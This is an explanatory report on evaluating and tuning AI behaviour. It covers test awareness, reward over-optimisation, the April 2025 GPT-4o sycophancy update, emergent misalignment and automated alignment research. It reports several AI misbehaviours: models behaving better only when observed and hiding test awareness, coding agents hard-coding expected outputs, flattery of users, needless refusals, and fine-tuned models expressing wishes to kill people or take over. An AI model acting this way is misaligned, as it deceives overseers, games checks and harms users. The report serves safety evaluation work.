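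A fall in spontaneous remarks about being tested is harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by AISI of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

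A third approach is to look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers find a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones in one set of examples, then check whether it also separates them in another set. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It concludes that awareness rises with model size as a power law, but it leaves out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend.

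*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, with more sizes from some families, and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. The signal also didn't reliably predict what a model would say. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest signal, at 0.87, but when asked, it identified tests only about as well as chance.

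Both studies report the result from each model's best-performing layer. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to get a high score by luck, so the evidence that awareness rises with parameter count alone is weak. There is stronger evidence that newer commercial models recognise tests better, and this matters more to evaluators because they have to test new releases.

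Reading a model's activations isn't yet a reliable way to catch it silently recognizing a test either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried ten activation probes and two other families of methods, without using any information about what the symbol meant. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, although this model relied on fairly obvious cues.

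It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a more worrying finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so they may have improved partly by behaving better only when observed. Evaluators should measure how much awareness affects each behaviour instead of assuming that it always matters.

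### Realistic scenarios and data from real use

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognize as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios, along with measures to make its simulations more realistic. AISI has gone further by running models in a real coding harness on a real codebase to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

How often Donnelly and colleagues' trained model added its symbol depended heavily on the task. It added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions look like an exam, but on none of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of harmful jobs for agents. It added the symbol to 15% of answers in real user conversations, compared with 5% on a standard set of harmful requests. Either the model makes mistakes or some real users send it exam questions, so the symbol isn't a perfect measure of realism.

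Evaluators can start from real conversations instead of inventing the user. They remove the model's last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and measure how often the behaviour appears. Real conversations also give roughly the right mix of situations. However, another model wrote the earlier replies, and Li and colleagues found that its style affected how test-like a conversation looked even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible.

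Real conversations have other limits. Outside evaluators rarely have access to them, and users may object to their use. Past conversations don't include the tasks that people will give a stronger model. For an agent that sends emails or moves money, the evaluator still has to simulate the tools, and the agent may detect the test if the simulation is careless.

To estimate the remaining bias, an evaluator can write each scenario in two versions, one realistic and one with obvious signs of a test, and assign them at random. If a model deceives in 9% of the realistic versions and 3% of the obvious ones, its behaviour probably depends on whether it recognises a test, and even the 9% may be too low. If both rates are 9%, test awareness probably isn't distorting this measurement much. The two versions should differ as little as possible, since any other change could affect the behaviour.

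### Consistent and random errors

Two models can misbehave equally often for very different reasons. One might fail every time in a few situations, while the other fails occasionally in all of them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases by running each model on the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

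incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two coding models each pass 80% of software tests. Model A has an 80% chance of passing each test. Its error is 0.20, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.16 is variance, so its incoherence is 80%. Model B always passes the same 80% of tests and always fails the rest. Its error is also 0.20, but all of it is bias², so its incoherence is zero.

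The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, even though accuracy was similar.

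Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it steadily.

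Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for the kinds of error they measured. Most of their tasks had a known right answer, and they believe none involved a badly specified training goal, which is where they expect consistent error to dominate. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while random errors become rarer. If Model A's chance of passing each test rises from 80% to 95%, its variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.05, but its incoherence rises from 80% to 95%.

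Separating bias from variance is useful because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell as expected for up to 32 answers. Averaging can help a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but it can't undo an agent's actions, such as deleting a database. If an agent misbehaves every time in certain situations, repeating the task won't help, and the developer has to retrain it or keep it out of those situations. Evaluators should therefore run each scenario several times and report how the failures are distributed.

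## Training against a metric and knowing when to stop

A developer who retrains a model to change its behaviour needs a score that software can compute for thousands of answers at every training step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training software makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n selection is simpler. It leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

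### Where the reward comes from

One source of rewards is a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number r for each answer. Developers fit it to pairs of answers in which a person or a model judge has picked the better one. The usual formula, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues give it in *RewardBench 2* (2025), is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

so an answer with a reward of 1.5 should beat one with a reward of 0.5 about 73% of the time.

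A rubric can also supply the reward. A model judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the answer misses only the one worth 3, its reward is 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check, such as a software test, is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can mark.

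All of these are proxy measures, scores that training optimises in place of the real goal. A company that wants a better medical chatbot can't have doctors grade every training answer, so it uses a cheap judge and a rubric. It can still have doctors grade a few hundred answers now and then. Their grades are a reference measure, which is slower but more trusted. The company keeps these grades out of training and uses them to check the proxy. The proxy score usually keeps rising after over-optimisation begins and the answers stop improving, so the company needs a separate measure to detect the problem.

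### The gold reward model experiment

Tracing over-optimisation with human graders would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by having a large reward model stand in for people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called this the gold model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher.
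3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels.
4. They optimised the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

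best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score changes as follows:

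| Answers to choose from (n) | Divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The score peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from only 100 gives 94% of the peak score, so stopping somewhat early loses little in this example. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

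Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores is luck. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then

share of the proxy's gain that is real = gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. But noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the answers become less like the ones it learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length, even in answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is mostly responsible for β.

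One prompt in their paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers and a description of a tornado from 100. From the first pick to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore an imperfect substitute for people. People may also prefer an answer that only looks good or flatters them, and the experiment doesn't capture that.

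### What moves the turning point

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, as the reward model grew, α stayed about the same and β fell, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 1,400 answers to about 180,000 and raises the gold score there from 1.25 to 1.67.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

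Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

largest real gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also suggests how to set K. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence, which in best-of-n means choosing from roughly ten times as many answers.

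The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and need to be repeated with actual training and human preferences.

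It is less clear what happens as the model being trained grows. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion one when both were trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on the real goal. These results don't settle what a much stronger model would do, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward.

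### Rubric rewards

Training against rubrics produces the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o-mini's scores for those answers climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

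A harsher judge would give lower scores throughout, so harshness alone can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the answers also became more repetitive and template-like, which supports the researchers' view that the model was learning shortcuts.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving the goal behind it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at which criteria the model learned to exploit. They used three leading models as a reference panel and measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Many errors were simple, such as crediting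 an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The pattern was similar when the model in training had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

A better judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead, so other rubrics are likely to have the same imbalance.

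### Automatic checks and reasoning models

Automatic checks don't have a judge's biases, but models can still exploit gaps in them. For example, a coding model can recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the rate of such exploits in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before training to 41% after it. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after training on example solutions to 17% after reinforcement learning. The exploits also appeared on HumanEval, an ordinary coding test outside the training environment.

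*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents. The agents wrote the expected answers into their code on 0% to 2.1% of clear problems and on 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones, where the tests reject some solutions that could be considered correct. The percentages for ambiguous problems are all multiples of one-ninth, so there may have been as few as nine of them. The difference is still large, and it suggests that repairing bad tests is one of the easier ways to reduce cheating.

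Newer models don't always cheat more. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the cheating rate fell as capability rose. EvilGenie can't rule out that stronger models cheat on problems harder than the ones it contains. That would be consistent with the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks.

### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict training results

Testing a reward model in a full training run is expensive, so developers often choose one by its benchmark score. In RewardBench 2, the reward model usually has to score the correct answer higher than three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' scores on the benchmark and their performance in best-of-16 selection.

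The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran training with 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results if they suited the model being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different lineage than the model being trained, as when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model.

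Other studies also find weak links between benchmark accuracy and training results. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the benchmark score. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the trained model toward longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

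A reward model's accuracy predicts training results poorly, partly because it counts every mistake equally, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains. Ranking two bad answers in the wrong order lowers accuracy but does no harm if the trained model never writes either one. Overrating a single bad answer that the model writes often could ruin the training run. The paper's alternative scores, which account for this harm, usually predicted training results better, though the correlation could still be weak.

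More specific benchmarks can do better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained models with 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while one designed for cultural awareness explained more than 60%. R-Align's own score, which also measures whether a judge gives sound reasons for its choices, correlated at 0.947 with training results on one benchmark. These results are encouraging, but each comes from the team that proposed the benchmark or score.

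### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Keeps the model from near the peak | Regular grading with a reference measure |
| Penalising divergence | Slows over-optimisation; can fail if rare answers have huge errors | Little computation, but the developer has to tune the penalty |
| Several reward models | Reduces hacking of errors they don't share | Memory and computing for each extra model |
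| Refreshing the labels | Corrects the reward model on the answers the new model writes | New labels and a new reward model each round |
| A reference measure kept out of training | Shows when the proxy has stopped working | Expert or expensive judge time |

Stopping early is probably the best value, and it requires a reference measure. Suppose the training judge grades 2,000 answers per step, and the reference judge costs 20 times as much per answer. Using the reference judge for everything would multiply the grading bill by 20. Using it to grade 500 separate answers every 20 steps would add only 25%.

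Yang and colleagues' results show how much early stopping helps. Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time, and it adds almost no overhead. On science questions, it raised the 8B model's average gold score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it near step 200 would have helped more. Dropout is better seen as a way to limit the loss in quality when a team stops too late.

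Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that doesn't need an outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer compares how probable those answers are under the model with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference panel's peak score. The signal is a rough guide, and it wouldn't reveal an incomplete rubric.

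A divergence penalty subtracts part of the divergence from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. For example, a bug might give one useless answer a reward of 1,000. If the starting model writes that answer once in a billion times and the trained model writes it 1% of the time, the average reward rises by about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.15. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works, but a buggy marking program might have heavy-tailed ones.

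Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three of them score an answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, so training on the average could still reward an answer that exploits errors in two of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also tested taking the lowest score, here 0.1, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that some reward hacking persisted because all the reward models shared the same error. Reward models that differed from the pre-training stage onward worked better than ones that differed only in fine-tuning, which makes a good ensemble expensive to build from scratch.

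Collecting new labels deals with the cause more directly, because people or the gold model judge the unusual answers that training has produced. If a developer covers a total distance d in k rounds with new labels each time, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation declined from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the model could be optimised.

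### How selection uses up a reference measure

A developer can make a reference measure less reliable without training on it. Choosing the best of 20 model versions by their reference scores is best-of-n selection with n = 20, applied to models instead of answers. Some of the winner's lead is probably due to luck, as with the versions that developers tested on Arena.

Suppose the true quality of the 20 versions has a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2. On average, the top-scoring version will appear about 4.2 points better than the typical version. By the variance formula above, only a fifth of this lead, or about 0.8 points, is real. The same applies to early stopping, since the highest of 30 checkpoint scores is usually somewhat too high.

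When a team picks the highest-scoring of several equally good versions, luck inflates the winner's score by about 1.5 standard errors with 10 versions, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Because this error grows slowly, a precise reference measure can support many decisions. Grading more answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove the measure's consistent flaws. If the reference judge gives slightly higher scores to confident answers, and the team builds each new version on the last winner, the model will drift toward overconfidence even if no training step uses that judge.

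The first RewardBench may have become less reliable in this way. Developers used it widely to compare reward models, and by October 2024 *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores correlated with worse training results. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for the ones Malik's team had trained. They suggested that developers may have optimised for the old benchmark, but contamination could produce the same pattern.

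A team can slow this down by recording how many versions it has compared and regularly replacing some of the reference prompts. It should also keep a second set of prompts, ideally with different graders, for checking the final choice. If the team picks another version because of the result, the second set has become part of the selection, and the next final check needs new prompts.

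## Running a tuning experiment on model behaviour

Tuning a model's behaviour means training an existing model further so that it does something more or less often. If the model scores better afterwards, a developer still needs several comparisons to establish that the intended change caused the improvement and that the model is better overall.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| State the target rate and the acceptable side effects | Moving the goal after seeing the results |
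| Measure a baseline on the same test | Mistaking an easier test for a better model |
| Change one thing | Crediting the wrong change |
| Train a control the same way, without the ingredient under test | An effect that any further training would have |
| Vary the amount | Rejecting a method because of one badly chosen setting |
| Repeat with different random seeds | A lucky or unlucky training run |
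| Test on situations unlike the training examples | A model that has learned only those examples |
| Measure again after release | A test that doesn't resemble real use |

### A worked case

Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' false claims 20% of the time, on questions it answers correctly without such a prompt. The developer wants to bring this below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary questions may fall by at most one percentage point, and the model may wrongly contradict at most 4% of users who are right. The developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of examples) on conversations in which the assistant corrects a false claim. These invented results are averages over three seeds:

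| Training examples | Agrees with false claims | Contradicts correct users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 20% | 2% | 80.0% |
| 8,000 ordinary conversations (control) | 18% | 2% | 79.6% |
| 500 corrections | 11% | 3% | 79.9% |
| 2,000 corrections | 6% | 6% | 79.8% |
| 8,000 corrections | 3% | 14% | 79.5% |
| 4,000 corrections and 4,000 confirmations of true claims | 4% | 3% | 79.5% |

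With 8,000 corrections, the model meets the target and stays within the accuracy limit, but it contradicts 14% of correct users. It has partly learned to disagree with whatever the user claims. If 90% of users' claims are true, the original model makes 38 mistakes per 1,000 claims, accepting 20 false ones and rejecting 18 true ones. The tuned model makes 129, accepting 3 false claims and rejecting 126 true ones. A test containing only false claims would have shown only the improvement.

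Replacing half of the corrections with conversations in which the user is right brings every rate within its limit and cuts the mistakes to 31 per 1,000 claims. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes two methods for reducing deception, one designed by a person and one by an AI agent, that include true statements for the same reason.

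Checking the accuracy limit requires a large test. The observed loss is 0.5 points, so to show that the true loss is under one point, the 95% margin on the loss must be below 0.5 points. If the two models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9, this takes about 4,900 questions.

Averages over seeds can also hide a bad run. If the three seeds of the mixed version gave 3%, 3% and 6%, the method usually works, but one of the three models misses the target. The developer should test the exact model it plans to release on new conversations, including ones with new subjects and users who keep arguing. If the rate in real conversations after release is 8%, the false claims in the test were probably easier to reject than the ones users make.

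### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI skipped a crucial measurement when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

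Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on what users like give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signals have 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises their weight to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately helps identify the cause of a problem, but the developer also has to test the exact combination it will release.

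Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and so did the results of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no launch test tracked it. OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well.

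The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured something close to what the new reward was training for. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial. A useful reference measure would have graded the answers against a definition of sycophancy, whether or not users liked them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try certain updates before release.

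### Why side-effect tests need to be broad

A sycophancy test would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem, but some side effects have no obvious connection to the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model then answered unrelated questions by expressing a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly much more broadly, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

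*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice didn't cause this, so fine-tuning alone can't explain it. When the researchers varied the proportion of bad examples, misalignment appeared with 25% subtly wrong health advice, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure.

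A developer who tested such a model only on car maintenance would find the bad advice but miss the suggested robbery. Tests for side effects should therefore include open questions on unrelated subjects and cover deception, refusal and other behaviour the developer didn't intend to change. The developer should also choose the questions before seeing any answers. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its researchers selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

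Emergent misalignment is also less universal than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and compared their completions of 240 neutral prompts. Two models became significantly more misaligned than their controls on both seeds, and three did so on only one. A developer who ran only one seed could have reached either conclusion about those three. In the runs that showed the effect, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it appeared. Stopping early can therefore help if the developer runs broad tests during training as well as at the end.

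### Persona vectors as an early warning

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are an attempt to detect a change in character from a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers calculate one. They collect answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and answers that don't. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

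v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

An answer's position along this direction is the projection of its activation a onto v, or a · v / ‖v‖. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and an answer with activation (2.5, 4) would have a projection of 2.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Researchers can also steer a model by adding αv to its activations as it writes, using a negative α to suppress the trait.

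A developer can predict how a dataset will affect the trait by comparing the projections of the dataset's answers with those of the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's projections are higher, training on it will probably strengthen the trait. The comparison takes little enough compute to run before training, and it could identify individual examples to remove.

Wang and colleagues' results with a related method support the idea of an early warning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and found one they named "toxic persona". In their main comparison, the increase in this feature's activation after training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment. However,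 they found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and predicting an unfamiliar problem would be harder.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested whether steering with persona vectors during training stops a model from picking up a trait from its fine-tuning data. Without steering, fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering kept the answers coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. It also changed how models handled harmful requests, usually making them safer, with an exception in one sycophancy experiment on a Llama model. Each result came from a single run.

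A vector also shouldn't replace tests of the finished model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in a model's training could still steer the finished model. But according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), it is still an open question whether findings about a model's traits carry over to other models or survive fine-tuning. Developers should recompute the vectors for each model and treat a change in projection as a reason to investigate.

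### What automated researchers can do with a trusted measure

Once a developer has a measure it trusts, software can do much of the tuning. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Chen and colleagues later ran a larger study, in August 2026, using agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading papers, proposing training methods and building on each other's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

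Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, which penalises neglecting any one of them. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps gives an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. The best methods had these results:

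| Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

All ten top-ranked methods also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In multi-turn audits with Petri, the selected methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. But even 221 attempts closed only 26% of the gap on sycophancy, whereas going from 20% to 5%, as in the worked case, means closing 75%. The tests and models differ, but a good measure doesn't guarantee that a solution can be found.

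For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Anthropic contrasts 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average for the human proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The study shows that cheap, repeated attempts are valuable, but it is much weaker evidence that AI agents have better ideas than people.

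The claim that the methods preserved general capability is also weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its 95% interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method usually failed only if its score dropped by more than 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

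Chen and colleagues also found real cases where agents met a target by causing a different problem. When agents optimised only the refusal benchmark HarmBench, the methods that failed a separate check for needless refusals closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the single-benchmark experiments, one rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Another method, tuned on a single prompt-injection test, closed 71% of the gap on that test and 69% on an unseen one. On two others, it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. Passing one unseen test is not enough to show that a method works broadly. Adding tests during tuning makes this kind of narrow success harder.

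For failures that are easy to measure, these results support Anthropic's view that the bottleneck is moving from finding methods to designing tests that agents can optimise without overfitting. They don't show that automation will work where people can't tell good results from bad ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in those cases optimisation would favour the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

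### Whether results carry over to a larger model

Small models take little enough compute that developers can test many doses and seeds, but the model they want to release may be hundreds of times larger. Chen and colleagues repeated their selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements on unseen benchmarks remained for all ten failures. In four cases, the larger model also came from a different family. This is encouraging evidence that a training recipe can transfer to larger models, although the largest one tested had only 14 billion parameters.

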